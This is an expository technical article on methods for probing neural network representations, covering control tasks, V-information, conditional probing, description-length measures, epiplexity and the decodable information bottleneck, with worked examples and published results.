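A probe's result can be right even when its selectivity is low. Suppose a layer has one position for each word in the vocabulary, with a 1 for the current word and 0 everywhere else. A linear probe can learn any assignment of tags to words from this layer. If a feature depends only on the word, the probe reads it perfectly but has zero selectivity, because the layer provides only the word's identity.

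Control accuracy thus depends on the layer as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) makes the related objection that random labels do not guarantee that the representation lacks the information needed for the control task. Its prompt-based probe was 74% accurate on random part-of-speech tags. It would have ranked last in the comparison by selectivity, but another experiment in the paper pointed to the opposite conclusion.

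Control tasks are more convincing when they target a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning would lead to the right answer when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One control therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position, which preserved each position's success rate but broke any other link between states and labels. All 50 probes reported in the main text did better than their controls, with an average AUC advantage of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

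### The case for the strongest probe

Pimentel and colleagues rejected the distinction between a probe learning a task and a probe reading a layer. They argued that researchers who want the tightest lower bound on mutual information should use the probe with the lowest loss, however complex it is.

They also criticized control tasks for removing ambiguity. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag. The ideal solution is a lookup table that returns each word's tag from the training set and guesses the most frequent tag for new words. Maximizing selectivity therefore favours probes that memorize poorly, although memorizing words is part of knowing a language.

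The argument for the strongest probe is correct if mutual information is the target, but then there is little reason to probe layers at all. If BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself, a perfect probe would reveal nothing about BERT. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that it would measure a fact about language: how much the rest of the sentence adds to the grammatical information in the word alone. Their probes found 0.16 bits more information about English parts of speech in BERT than in fastText, and 0.55 bits more about grammatical relations. For parts of speech, they found a gain in only five of eleven languages.

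V-information avoids this problem because it describes the layer and the decoder family together, so there is no need to separate their contributions. From this point of view, a linear probe's 71.2% on random tags measures how well linear decoders can read a different feature, so it is not a defect.

The choice of V then needs a justification from outside the theory. *Conditional probing* treats V as a hypothesis about how a layer encodes a feature. For example, Hewitt and Manning proposed that distances in a sentence's grammatical tree correspond to squared distances between word vectors after a linear transformation. That hypothesis defines a family of decoders, and the V-information measures how well the hypothesis fits.

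Another good reason to choose a family is that it matches an actual reader. The *logit lens* applies a language model's own output matrix to an earlier layer, as if that layer were the last. With it, Yan found that the correct sum first became the top prediction between layers 23 and 31, although linear probes, tested on a different set of sums, could identify sums from layer 19. Rezaei Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026), in *Is One Layer Enough?*, found a similar gap in models that predict from tables of data. Decoders trained separately for each layer performed well early in the network, but the original decoder performed well only later. A single fixed decoder does not satisfy optional ignorance, so it may do worse than the no-input forecast. Adding constant forecasts to the family solves this.

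*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) also discourages memorization, but it does so by penalizing the decoder's complexity as well as its errors.

### What a layer adds to a baseline

Hewitt and Liang suspected that word identity distorts comparisons between layers. Linear probes predicted parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first contextual layer (97.2%) than from its second (96.6%), but selectivity was higher for the second layer (31.4) than for the first (26.0). The probes may have been more accurate on the first layer because it makes the word easier to recognize, and the word is a strong clue to its part of speech.

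*Conditional probing* tests this by giving the word's identity to both of the probes it compares. Let B be a baseline, such as the fixed word vector from the embedding layer. One probe sees B and the layer T side by side, and the other sees B with zeros in place of T. The difference between their losses estimates the *conditional V-information*:

Iᵥ(T → Y | B) = Hᵥ(Y|B) − Hᵥ(Y|B,T)

The more common method, *baselined probing*, trains one probe on T alone and another on B alone. It estimates

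Iᵥ(T → Y) − Iᵥ(B → Y) = Hᵥ(Y|B) − Hᵥ(Y|T)

This penalizes T for lacking any information that B contains. Suppose a text has equally many nouns and verbs, and the word alone determines the part of speech for 80% of them. The other 20% are ambiguous and equally likely to be either. B is 1 for a word that is always a noun, −1 for one that is always a verb, and 0 for an ambiguous word. T is 0 for unambiguous words and either 1 or −1 for ambiguous ones, depending on their part of speech in the sentence.

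A logistic decoder gets 0.8 bits from B and 0.2 bits from T. Baselined probing therefore gives T a score of −0.6 bits, as if it were useless. With both B and T, the decoder can recover the full bit, so the conditional V-information is 0.2 bits, which is the amount T contributes.

Subtracting the baselined score from the conditional one leaves

Hᵥ(Y|T) − Hᵥ(Y|B,T) = Iᵥ(B → Y | T)

which is what the baseline would add to the layer. For unlimited decoders this is zero whenever T determines B, so the two methods agree. For linear decoders they can differ, because a layer may contain the word's identity in a form that they cannot read.

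In ELMo, baselined probing gave 0.20 bits about coarse parts of speech for the first contextual layer and 0.16 for the second. Conditional probing, which gives the probe the word vectors as well as the layer, gave 0.22 and 0.20 bits. The second layer gained more from the added word vectors, so the gap between the layers halved. For grammatical relations, the gap shrank proportionally less, from 0.18 to 0.13 bits.

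In RoBERTa, a relative of BERT with twelve contextual layers, baselined probing suggested that information about parts of speech fades in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that the fading mainly affects information already available from the word vectors in the embedding layer, and that the rest persists much deeper. Conditioning on the word vectors did not change the results for named entities or sentiment.

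Conditional probing measures what a layer adds to a baseline, so its score can also include information that the layer does not contain by itself. Suppose the baseline B and the target Y are independent fair bits, and the layer T is their XOR. T alone is independent of Y, but if V includes decoders that can compute XOR, T adds a full bit of information about Y once B is known.

### How two layers can change places

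Changing V can change how two layers rank. Suppose an input consists of two independent fair bits a and b and a third independent bit n, which is 1 with probability 0.1. The feature Y is the XOR of a and b. The first layer passes on all three bits. The second layer outputs only the XOR of Y and n, which is a copy of Y that is wrong 10% of the time.

| Decoder family | V-information, first layer | V-information, second layer |
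|---|---|---|
| Logistic decoders | 0 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Any function of the layer | 1 bit | 0.53 bits |

The second layer has done the difficult computation but lost some information, so a logistic decoder does better with it than with the first layer, while an unlimited decoder does worse. Neither ranking of the two layers is more correct than the other.

Whenever linear probes on whole layers of a real network show that a feature becomes more readable with depth, the data processing inequality implies that a sufficiently large decoder family V would remove or reverse the difference. A claim that a feature "emerges" at layer 19 is therefore incomplete without the decoder family it applies to.

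Hewitt and Liang compared ELMo's second contextual layer with an untrained network that processed the same word vectors. The trained layer scored higher with a linear probe (96.6% vs. 96.3%) but lower with a hidden-layer probe (97.0% vs. 97.1%). These differences are small enough to be noise, but someone who used only the hidden-layer probe might have concluded that training had added nothing.

In other cases, the pattern across layers stays similar when the decoder changes. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) reports that nonlinear probes raised accuracy without changing the conclusions. Accuracy for Qwen2.5-VL-7B rose through layer 20 and then fell with both linear and nonlinear probes.

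### Features that linear decoders miss

Linear decoders seem to miss little in many recent experiments. *Heard but Not Heeded* (2026) examined what audio-language models encode about a speaker's voice beyond the words. At 19 selected layers in four models, a probe with 256 hidden units did 1.0 percentage point worse on average than a linear probe, with differences ranging from 4.1 points worse to 0.4 points better. A network of this size can closely imitate a linear probe, so the best such network should not be clearly worse. The negative differences are therefore probably due to problems in training, which could also hide a small advantage for nonlinear decoders.

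*Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) compared the selectivity of linear and hidden-layer probes for a word's inflection and its dictionary form. In English, Chinese, German, French and Russian, the hidden-layer probe was mostly no more selective than the linear one, and often less. In Turkish, it was more selective for several families of models, especially for dictionary forms. Selectivity is an imperfect test because a hidden-layer probe may predict the real feature more accurately and still be less selective if its accuracy on random labels improves even more.

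The clearest recent evidence of missed features comes from *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), which studied *function vectors*. Adding such a vector to a language model's activations makes the model perform a particular task. In 10 of the 72 combinations of model and task, this worked but the logit lens could not find the answer in the intermediate layers. A two-layer nonlinear probe recovered the answer in 5 of those 10. In the other 5, none of the tested decoders could find it.

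However, the only linear readers in this comparison were the model's own output matrix and a version that could also adjust the scale and offset of each activation. A linear probe trained from scratch would have been less restricted and might have found some of the missing answers. The experiment shows that a nonlinear decoder can read some information that the output matrix cannot, but it doesn't show that no linear decoder could read it.

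The same experiment supports Hewitt and Liang's concern about powerful probes. The nonlinear probe's top ten guesses included the correct colour of an object in 82–88% of cases, depending on the model, and the correct control label in 88–99%. Without the control, colour would have seemed decodable in all six models.

Allowing every nonlinear decoder would bring back the problem with mutual information, so the choice of nonlinear family matters. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) starts from the fact that two networks can perform the same computation with different hidden coordinates. This suggests choosing a family that does not depend on arbitrary coordinates. Linear decoders meet this standard for invertible linear changes of coordinates, because a change in the decoder's weights can always compensate. Decoders that use all products of two activations also meet it and, unlike linear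 decoders, can read XOR. But a layer of 4,096 activations has more than 8 million such products, so a probe would need a lot of data or strong regularization.

### What comparisons between representations inherit

Researchers also compare layers with each other, often without mentioning a decoder. Almudévar and Ortega argue that these comparisons depend on a decoder family too.

One method is *stitching*. A researcher trains a small map, the stitcher, from a layer Z₁ of one network to a layer Z₂ of another, then feeds the result into the second network's remaining layers. Suppose that those layers have a loss of 0.3 bits with their normal input Z₂ and 0.5 bits with the best stitched input. Let V contain only the two ways of using these layers, directly on Z₂ or on a stitched version of Z₁. A decoder that sees both Z₁ and Z₂ can choose the better way, so Z₂ adds 0.2 bits to Z₁:

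Iᵥ(Z₂ → Y | Z₁) = max(0, stitched loss − normal loss)

If the stitched version does at least as well, the result is zero. Z₂ could still add information for other decoders, because no decoder in this family can combine the two layers. A richer stitcher can also lower the result even if neither network changes.

Stitching, like V-information, is asymmetric. An early layer can always replace a later one in the same network if the stitcher is allowed to perform the computation between them, but the later layer may have discarded information needed to replace the earlier one. In experiments with image classifiers, Almudévar and Ortega found that success often differed between the two directions, so they recommend testing both and using the lower score.

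The similarity between two layers also depends on which feature is tested. When networks trained on 100 classes of images were stitched together and tested on those classes and on 20 broader groups, similarity was almost always higher for the broader groups, since two layers can differ in fine details and still agree on the general category. Layers that could reconstruct each other well nearly always supported similar predictions, but so did many pairs that could not.

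Some popular similarity scores require no training. *Centered kernel alignment* (CKA) compares how similar pairs of examples are in each of the two layers, and *representational similarity analysis* (RSA) compares the rank order of the distances between examples. Almudévar and Ortega measured how much of one layer's variance could be explained by applying an approximate rotation and uniform scaling to the other, then compared the similarity scores with that share. The R² for this comparison was 0.937 for CKA, 0.912 for RSA and 0.650 for SVCCA, a method that keeps only the strongest directions of each layer. They tested this only on simple fully connected image classifiers, and their wider experiments did not include transformers.

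CKA therefore behaves roughly like a comparison with a rigid decoder family, and it can disagree with linear probes. In a layer of 100 uncorrelated activations with equal variance, multiplying one activation by 10 gives a CKA of only 0.20 between the old and new layers. Yet every linear decoder for one layer has an exact equivalent for the other, so the two layers have the same V-information about every feature when the decoders are linear. Rezaei Balef and colleagues found layers in tabular models whose vectors pointed in similar directions although their CKA was low, and suggested that this kind of stretching might be the cause. If so, the low CKA does not mean that a linear probe would read anything different from the two layers.

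## Can the effort of decoding be measured directly?

V-information does not depend on how hard the best decoder is to learn, and a probe's final accuracy may not reflect that difficulty either. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov trained a probe with two hidden layers on ELMo's fixed word vectors. It predicted parts of speech with 93.7% accuracy and the random tags of a control task with 96.3%. Judged by accuracy, the vectors encode the random tags better, although the probe had to memorize those tags word by word.

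Voita and Titov measured the effort of this learning by treating probing as a communication problem. Alice has a layer's activation vectors and their labels, Bob has only the vectors, and Alice has to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If Bob already had her trained probe, and it assigned probability p to the correct label, she could send that label in −log₂ p bits, which is the probe's log loss. He doesn't have it, so Alice must also convey the probe, either directly or through the labels. The total number of bits is the *description length* of the labels. This length is short only if the probe predicts well and takes few bits to convey.

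### Sending the labels in blocks

The *online* or *prequential* code conveys the probe through the labels:

1. Alice and Bob agree on the probe's architecture, its starting weights and the training procedure.
2. Alice sends a first block of labels at the uniform rate, which is log₂ K bits per label if there are K possible labels.
3. Both train the probe on all the labels sent so far, so they end up with identical probes.
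4. Alice uses this probe to code the next block. They repeat steps 3 and 4 until Bob has every label.

Researchers don't need to send anything in practice. They train the probe on larger and larger parts of the data, record its log loss on the next block each time, and add up the losses. Voita and Titov's first block was 0.1% of the data, and the training set then roughly doubled at each step.

Suppose two probes of the same design, A and B, read a binary feature from different layers. There are 1,000 labels, in blocks of 100, 100, 200 and 600.

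| Block | Probe A, bits per label | Probe A, total | Probe B, bits per label | Probe B, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 labels | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Next 100 | 0.2 | 20 | 0.8 | 80 |
| Next 200 | 0.1 | 20 | 0.4 | 80 |
| Last 600 | 0.05 | 30 | 0.05 | 30 |
| All 1,000 | | 170 | | 290 |

Both probes end with the same accuracy and a loss of 0.05 bits, so the estimated V-information is 0.95 bits for both layers if the two labels are equally common. The description length is 170 bits for probe A and 290 bits for probe B because probe B needed more labeled examples to reach that loss.

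If Bob had already had the final probe, sending the labels would have taken 1,000 × 0.05 = 50 bits. Voita and Titov attribute the rest of the online code to the probe, which is 120 bits for A and 240 for B. The first block, which is sent with a uniform code, contributes 95 bits to each figure, so the absolute figures depend heavily on the choice of blocks. The 120-bit difference between the probes comes entirely from the second and third blocks.

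### Sending the probe itself

Voita and Titov's second method, the *variational code*, charges for the probe's weights directly. Alice and Bob first agree on a probability distribution α over possible weights. Training then produces a second distribution β, which is narrow for weights that need exact values and wide for the others. The code length is

D(β‖α) + expected log loss on all the labels

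where the expectation is over weights drawn from β, and training chooses β to minimize the sum. To see how the first term works, let α be a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A weight with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1 costs 3.3 bits. Specifying it ten times more precisely costs 6.6 bits, and a weight that stays at α costs nothing. Voita and Titov used a different α, which favours removing units that the probe doesn't need.

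Their variational probe for ELMo's first contextual layer started with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. Training reduced these to 55 and 35 units for parts of speech, but only to 272 and 260 for the random tags. Training thus determined the probe's size, which Hewitt and Liang had chosen by hand.

The two codes generally agreed, and Voita and Titov concluded that learning from little data and working with a small probe both reflect the strength of the regularity that links a layer to the labels. The codes do not always agree, though. Voita and Titov mention that Blier and Ollivier, who worked with images, got much worse compression from a variational code than from an online one.

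A short description can also be practically impossible to find. Suppose a layer contains a binary feature only in encrypted form, under a single key. If Alice sent the key and a short decryption program, she would need almost no further bits to send the labels. But no feasible training procedure would discover the key, so the online code would use about 1 bit per label however many labels she sent. Any variational code we could compute would fail in the same way, because its weights also come from training. The code lengths that researchers report therefore depend on what a particular learner can find, and may be far above the true minimum.

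### Random tags and untrained encoders

The two codes gave these results for ELMo, in thousands of bits (kbits), with about 950,000 training labels:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, parts of speech | Accuracy, random tags | Online code, parts of speech | Online code, random tags | Variational code, parts of speech | Variational code, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 | 163 | 267 |
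| First contextual | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 | 85 | 470 |
| Second contextual | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 | 103 | 612 |

For the word vectors, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the parts of speech, but the random tags needed a much longer code. The gap in effort is probably even larger than the gap in code length. A word always has the same random tag, but its part of speech can depend on context, so part of the 173 kbits for parts of speech is uncertainty that no probe of the word vectors could remove. When Voita and Titov split each code into a part for the probe and a part for the remaining errors, the probe's part was several times larger for the random tags.

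Description length was also more stable than accuracy. In eight of ten probe designs tried on the word vectors, accuracy was higher for the random tags, while the code was shorter for parts of speech in all ten. The accuracy ranking of the two contextual layers also changed with the random seed. The first layer scored 97.48% and the second 97.31% with one seed, but 97.38% and 97.48% with another. The code lengths differed clearly between the layers with all five seeds.

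The second comparison was with an untrained encoder. Voita and Titov kept ELMo's trained word vectors but replaced all the weights above them with random matrices. Four of their seven tasks show the range of results for the first contextual layer, with online codes in kbits:

| Task | Accuracy, trained | Accuracy, untrained | Code, trained | Code, untrained | Code, word vectors alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
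| Part of speech | 97.8% | 95.7% | 192 | 294 | 462 |
| Type of phrase | 86.4% | 77.6% | 570 | 1,081 | 1,149 |
| Semantic role (who did what to whom) | 91.9% | 84.4% | 212 | 365 | 381 |
| Whether two expressions refer to the same thing | 92.9% | 90.7% | 51 | 65 | 60 |

The online code was shorter for the trained encoder than for the untrained one in all seven tasks. The variational code was also shorter, except at the second layer for the last task in the table, where it was 56.8 kbits for the trained encoder and 54.3 kbits for the untrained one.

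Description length's apparent advantage over accuracy is partly a matter of scale. Accuracies of 97.8% and 95.7% look close, but the untrained encoder makes nearly twice as many errors, and its code is only 1.5 times as long. The word vectors provide stronger evidence for description length, because there it reverses the order given by accuracy.

### More labels can reverse a ranking

In *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) objected that description length depends on how many labels the researcher has. They plot a probe's expected loss on new examples against the number of labels n it has trained on. The final loss is one point on this curve, and the description length is the area under the curve from 0 to n. Mutual information corresponds to the loss the curve approaches with unlimited data, provided the probe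 is expressive enough. If the curves for two layers cross, both the final loss and the description length can favour one layer at small n and the other at large n.

Their theoretical example uses parity, which we can illustrate with an input of 100 random binary digits. The feature is whether a fixed but unknown subset of the digits contains an odd number of ones. One layer passes on all 100 digits, and another contains only a copy of the feature that is wrong 10% of the time.

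With the noisy copy, each label takes 0.469 bits to encode from the start, ignoring the few extra bits needed while learning to use the copy. With the 100 digits, a learner can treat each label as an equation and solve for the subset. Each label adds 1 bit to the code, or none if the earlier equations already imply it, so the total stops at 100 bits after slightly more than 100 labels. The noisy copy therefore has the shorter code with 150 labels (70 bits against 100) but the longer one with 1,000 labels (469 bits against 100).

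Whitney and colleagues found the same reversal in ELMo. With 461 part-of-speech labels, the word vectors had the shortest description length, at 885 nats, compared with 1,009 for the first contextual layer and 1,018 for the second. With 474,838 labels, the word vectors had the longest, at 92,403 nats, compared with 52,649 for the first contextual layer and 65,469 for the second.

They proposed two measures that start from a target loss ε instead of a number of labels. If L(i) is the expected loss after training on i labels, the *surplus description length* is

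Σ max(0, L(i) − ε)

summed over all i, without an upper limit. The *ε sample complexity* is the smallest n for which L(n) ≤ ε. Both assume that more data never makes the probe worse. Once its loss is below ε, further labels add nothing to either measure.

With ε = 0.1 bits, probe A from the first example has a surplus of 90 bits in the first block and 10 in the second, for a total of 100. Probe B has a surplus of 90 + 70 + 60 = 220 bits. Probe A reaches the target after training on 200 labels and probe B after 400. A further thousand labels at 0.05 bits each would raise the ordinary description lengths to 220 and 340 bits but would not change the surpluses or the number of labels each probe needs to reach the target.

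The new measures can also show when there is not enough data. In the ELMo experiment with 461 labels, no layer reached the target of 0.1, so the measures gave only lower bounds. With 474,838 labels, the surplus was 2,765 nats for the first contextual layer and 7,070 for the second. The word vectors still did not reach the target, so the measures showed only that their surplus was at least 40,883 nats.

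The ranking now depends on ε instead of n. In the parity example, a target of 0.5 bits favours the noisy copy, which meets it at once, but the copy can never meet a target of 0.1 bits. Whitney and colleagues consider this an improvement because the researcher has to state what counts as success. For research benchmarks, they suggest training a large model on the raw input and using its validation loss as ε.

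They acknowledge that their measures still depend on the learning algorithm as well as the layer. In the parity example, a learner that solves equations needs about 100 labels, but an ordinary neural probe trained by gradient descent would probably need far more. Sample complexity also counts labelled examples, not the computation needed to process them.

### Averaging over probes

*Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* (Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2021) uses a measure from Bayesian statistics called the *evidence*. It is the probability that a type of probe assigns to all the observed labels, averaged over the weights the probe might have before training. Suppose a simple type of probe can express 8 equally likely rules and a complex one 1,024, and exactly one rule in each gives the observed labels probability 1, while the rest give them probability 0. The evidence is then 1/8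 for the simple type and 1/1,024 for the complex type, or 3 and 10 bits after taking −log₂. The complex type scores worse because it could also have fitted many other sets of labels.

The evidence is the probability of the whole sequence of labels, which is the product of the probability of each label given the earlier ones. Its −log₂ is therefore the length of an online code whose predictions average over all weights that are plausible given the earlier labels. For neural probes, this average has to be approximated.

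The main practical difference is that Immer and colleagues chose the best probe for each representation instead of using a fixed one. The candidates ranged from linear probes to networks with two hidden layers, each with its own strength of regularization. Linear probes were rarely the best choice for properties of words, which is a reason not to equate "linearly readable" with "easy to learn". A linear probe was best for two tasks on whole sentences, but the evidence was hardly better than for random vectors, so the probe may have just been predicting the most common answer.

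Across 28 tasks, random vectors never had higher evidence than trained representations. But fastText did better than BERT on tense, and on all the word-level tasks in Turkish. This is consistent with the earlier argument that the best possible decoder for BERT must do at least as well as the best one for fastText, because evidence also reflects how hard the decoder is to learn. FastText builds its vectors from parts of words, which may make Turkish word endings easier to learn from.

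*Evaluating Representations with Readout Model Switching* makes the choice of probe part of the code. It computes the description length by combining the predictions of several probes and can switch between them as data accumulate, so it can use a simple probe while labels are scarce and a larger one later.

### Excess description length

Surplus description length requires a target, and the natural one, the lowest achievable loss, is usually unknown. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, replaced it with the loss that the final model actually has on test data:

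excess description length = online code length − n × final test loss

If the final test loss in our example is 0.05 bits, the excess is 170 − 50 = 120 bits for probe A and 290 − 50 = 240 bits for probe B. If the lowest achievable loss were 0.03 bits, the surplus over that loss would be 140 bits for A and 260 bits for B. The excess is never larger than this surplus, and the two are equal if training finds the best model.

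For purely random labels, the excess is close to zero. Sending a thousand coin tosses takes 1,000 bits, and the final model has a loss of 1 bit per new toss, so the excess is 1,000 − 1,000 = 0 bits. If the model overfits and its test loss rises to 1.2 bits, the excess is 1,000 − 1,200 = −200 bits. Donoway and colleagues prove that the expected excess cannot be negative if no training step raises the expected loss on new data.

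Unlike coin tosses, the random tags of a control task are predictable when the same words occur again, so the excess should be large. This is consistent with Voita and Titov's finding that the probe for these tags takes many bits to describe.

Donoway and colleagues developed the measure to find out whether fine-tuning a language model brings out an ability it already had or teaches it a new one. They expect the excess per example to fall steadily with more data if the model already had the ability, and to rise at first if the ability is new. They support this prediction with simplified models and leave the experiments to a companion paper.

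As the paper argues, a single binary label can reveal many bits about which rule governs the data by luck, but not on average. Suppose 1,024 rules are equally likely and only one of them gives a certain input the label 1. Seeing that label identifies the rule and supplies 10 bits, but the chance of seeing it is 1 in 1,024, so the input's label supplies about 0.01 bits on average. The paper overstates its case when it says that the mutual information between a label and the rule can be large even if the label's entropy is small, since the mutual information cannot exceed that entropy.

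Fine-tuning changes the network's representations, so the excess does not describe any fixed layer. Donoway and colleagues say that they are not measuring information at the level of representations. The same formula applied to a probe on a frozen layer would measure how much the probe learned.

### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues arrived at a similar calculation from a different question, which is how much structure a learner with limited computing power can find in a dataset. Consider all programs that assign probabilities to possible datasets and run within a time limit. Choose the program P for which

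length of P + expected log loss of P

is smallest. The length of this program is the *epiplexity* of the data, and its expected loss is the *time-bounded entropy*. The first is the structure that the learner can use, and the second is what still looks random to it.

The output of a good pseudorandom generator has almost no epiplexity, because no efficient program predicts it better than a very short one that assigns every outcome the same probability. Finzi and colleagues also trained language models to predict the behaviour of cellular automata, rows of cells that change according to a simple rule. One rule produced a repetitive pattern with little entropy or epiplexity. Another produced output that looked entirely random, with high entropy and no measurable epiplexity. A third produced complex patterns with high epiplexity, which the model gradually learned.

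Nobody can search all programs, so epiplexity is estimated from the training of neural networks. The simple estimate is the area between the loss curve and the final loss. In our example this is again 120 bits for probe A and 240 for probe B. This estimate is a heuristic. It subtracts one upper bound from another, so the result may not be an upper bound on the program's length. The argument behind it also doesn't guarantee that a program of that length would run within the time limit.

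Their more rigorous method, *requential coding*, trains a student network on synthetic data drawn from a teacher network. Each training step adds roughly the KL divergence between the teacher's and the student's predictions, and the total is the length of an explicit code from which the student can be rebuilt. Requential coding typically takes 2 to 10 times as long as the simple method. The simple method's estimates were usually several times larger, but both methods ranked similar datasets in much the same way.

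A small area above the final loss can mean that a feature was easy to learn or that the probe learned nothing. Adding a probe C, whose loss stays at 1 bit throughout, makes this clear:

| Measure | Probe A | Probe B | Probe C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final loss, bits per label | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Online code length, bits | 170 | 290 | 1,000 |
| Surplus description length at ε = 0.1, bits | 100 | 220 | at least 900 |
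| Sample complexity at ε = 0.1, labels | 200 | 400 | more than 1,000 |
| Area above the final loss, bits | 120 | 240 | 0 |

Anyone who uses the area to compare layers should therefore also report the final loss. Whitney and colleagues prefer a representation with a small surplus, because it makes a known task easy to learn. Finzi and colleagues look for training data with high epiplexity, because a model may be able to reuse the structure it learns. For instance, they trained models on chess games written either with the moves first or with the final position first. The position-first games had higher epiplexity, and the models trained on them were better at judging who was ahead but no better at solving chess puzzles.

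Epiplexity also changes with the computing budget, and not always in the same direction. For the automaton with complex patterns, it rose with the budget as the model learned more of the patterns, then dropped abruptly when the budget was large enough for the model to simulate the simple rule step by step.

Finzi and colleagues criticize V-entropy for limiting the time needed to make a prediction but not the time needed to find the predictor. Their estimates include both, because the program they count trains the network before using it. Their formal definition, however, limits only how long the program runs, so a program with a decryption key built in would qualify, as it would under V-information.

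Epiplexity has a conditional form, which measures the structure needed to predict labels from inputs, so one could in principle apply it to a single feature in a single layer. It would then give the length of the best program for predicting the feature. But a feature that no program within the time limit can predict would score close to zero, and so would a feature that is trivial to read. Epiplexity describes how much a bounded learner learns from a body of data, and we still need a separate measure of how readable one feature is in one layer.

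## Can the bottleneck be restated for a limited decoder?

Both terms of the information bottleneck measure information available to an unlimited decoder, so the bottleneck also penalizes details about the input that no practical decoder could use. Dubois, Kiela and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck*, replaced both terms with V-information.

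"Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck" describes the problem as a game. Alice chooses a decoder family V and a label Y to predict. Bob builds an encoder that turns each input X into a representation T. Alice then trains a decoder from V on a limited set of examples, and Bob wants her decoder to do well on new ones.

T is *V-sufficient* if no other representation has more V-information about the label. Some decoder in V can then predict the label from T as well as any decoder in V could from any other representation. If the input determines the label, the lowest achievable loss is zero even for a very simple V, because Bob's encoder can compute the label and output it as T.

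Alice may still not find that decoder, because another one may fit her training examples equally well and fail on new ones. This can happen if decoders in V can tell apart inputs that have the same label. Bob therefore also wants T to be *V-minimal*, which means that decoders in V can read as little as possible from it besides the label. He can measure this by giving arbitrary new labels to all the inputs in one class, such as photographs of lions, and calculating the V-information that T has about the new labels. He then averages this over all such labellings and all classes. V-information about X itself is undefined here, because a decoder that outputs a class cannot output a whole photograph. If the input determines the label, a V-sufficient T is V-minimal exactly when the average is zero.

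V-minimality is a weaker requirement than a small I(X;T). Suppose there are two photographs of lions and two of other things, all equally likely. The first coordinate of T is 1 for a lion and −1 otherwise. The second is 1 or −1 at random for one photograph in each class, and 2 or −2 at random for the other. An unlimited decoder can identify the photograph from the first coordinate and the size of the second, so I(X;T) is 2 bits, twice what the label requires. But the second coordinate averages 0 for every photograph, so it does not help a logistic decoder tell apart the two photographs in a class. For logistic decoders, T is both V-sufficient and V-minimal.

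### A guarantee for every trained decoder

By the main theorem, if T is V-sufficient and V-minimal, any decoder in V that gives Alice the lowest possible training loss also gives her the lowest achievable loss on new data.

The proof starts from a decoder that fits all the lion photographs in the training set but fails on some new ones. This decoder partly separates the training photographs of lions from the new ones, and "was in the training set" is one of the arbitrary labels in the definition. A modified version of the decoder would extract some V-information about that label from T, so T cannot have been V-minimal.

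The theorem assumes that the input determines the label, that inputs, representations and labels each have finitely many possible values, and that the training set contains every class. It also requires V to contain all constant forecasts, to allow the classes to swap names, and to include at least one decoder that can give each class a probability of 1. Finally, it must be possible to modify any decoder in V so that it gives one chosen representation any desired probability without changing the order of its forecasts across representations, including ties.

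Dubois and colleagues list logistic regression among the families that meet these conditions, but it fails the last condition in the example above, so the guarantee is less general than it appears. Suppose Alice trains only on the first photograph of each class and arrives at weights of 1,500 and 1,000 for the two coordinates. Every training score is at least 500 in the right direction, so the training loss is zero to within computer precision. For the second lion photograph, the score is 3,500 when the second coordinate is 2 but −500 when it is −2, so the decoder is confidently wrong half the time. To meet the condition, a logistic decoder would have to give the same forecast when the second coordinate is −1, 1 or 2 and a different one when it is −2, which is impossible.

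### Training against arbitrary labels

In practice, Bob trains his encoder to minimize

−Iᵥ(T → Y) + β × (average V-information about arbitrary labels)

Averaging over all possible labellings would take far too long, so Dubois and colleagues typically use three or four. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, they number the images within each class and use the digits of each number as labels. Cat number 627, for example, gets the labels 0, 6, 2 and 7. Four extra decoders with the same architecture as Alice's each learn to predict one digit, while the encoder learns to make their predictions fail.

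Dubois and colleagues also prove a bound on the error of estimating this objective from a sample, though they acknowledge that the bound is loose. For K classes, it includes the term β ln K. The penalty for arbitrary labels can never exceed β ln K, so the bound is informative only about the first part of the objective.

One experiment tested V-sufficiency alone by varying the widths of two decoders, the one Bob trained his representation for and the one Alice used. Alice did best when the widths matched. She did worst when her decoder was much narrower than the one Bob trained for, because it could not separate the classes in his representation.

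To test the full objective, they trained a large fully connected encoder on CIFAR-10 and gave Alice a decoder with one hidden layer of 128 units. The theorem concerns all decoders that fit the training data, so they also searched for one that did poorly on the test data, by minimizing the training loss minus a tenth of the test loss. Assigning equal probability to all ten classes would give a test loss of 2.30 nats.

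| How Bob trained the encoder | Test loss, ordinary decoder | Test loss, deliberately bad decoder |
|---|---|---|
| No regularization | 4.62 | 10.23 |
| Weight decay | 4.96 | 10.25 |
| Dropout | 1.49 | 1.90 |
| Variational information bottleneck | 1.76 | 1.82 |
| Decodable bottleneck, 2 hidden units | 1.47 | 1.54 |
| Decodable bottleneck, 128 hidden units | 1.38 | 1.41 |
| Decodable bottleneck, 8,192 hidden units | 1.74 | 1.94 |

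The decodable bottleneck worked best when its decoder family matched Alice's. In theory the larger family should also protect her, since her decoders cannot read anything that the larger family cannot, but it is harder to train against. The advantage over dropout may not hold in ordinary training. These experiments deliberately avoided other sources of regularization, such as large learning rates, and in a standard classification setting the decodable bottleneck did slightly worse than dropout.

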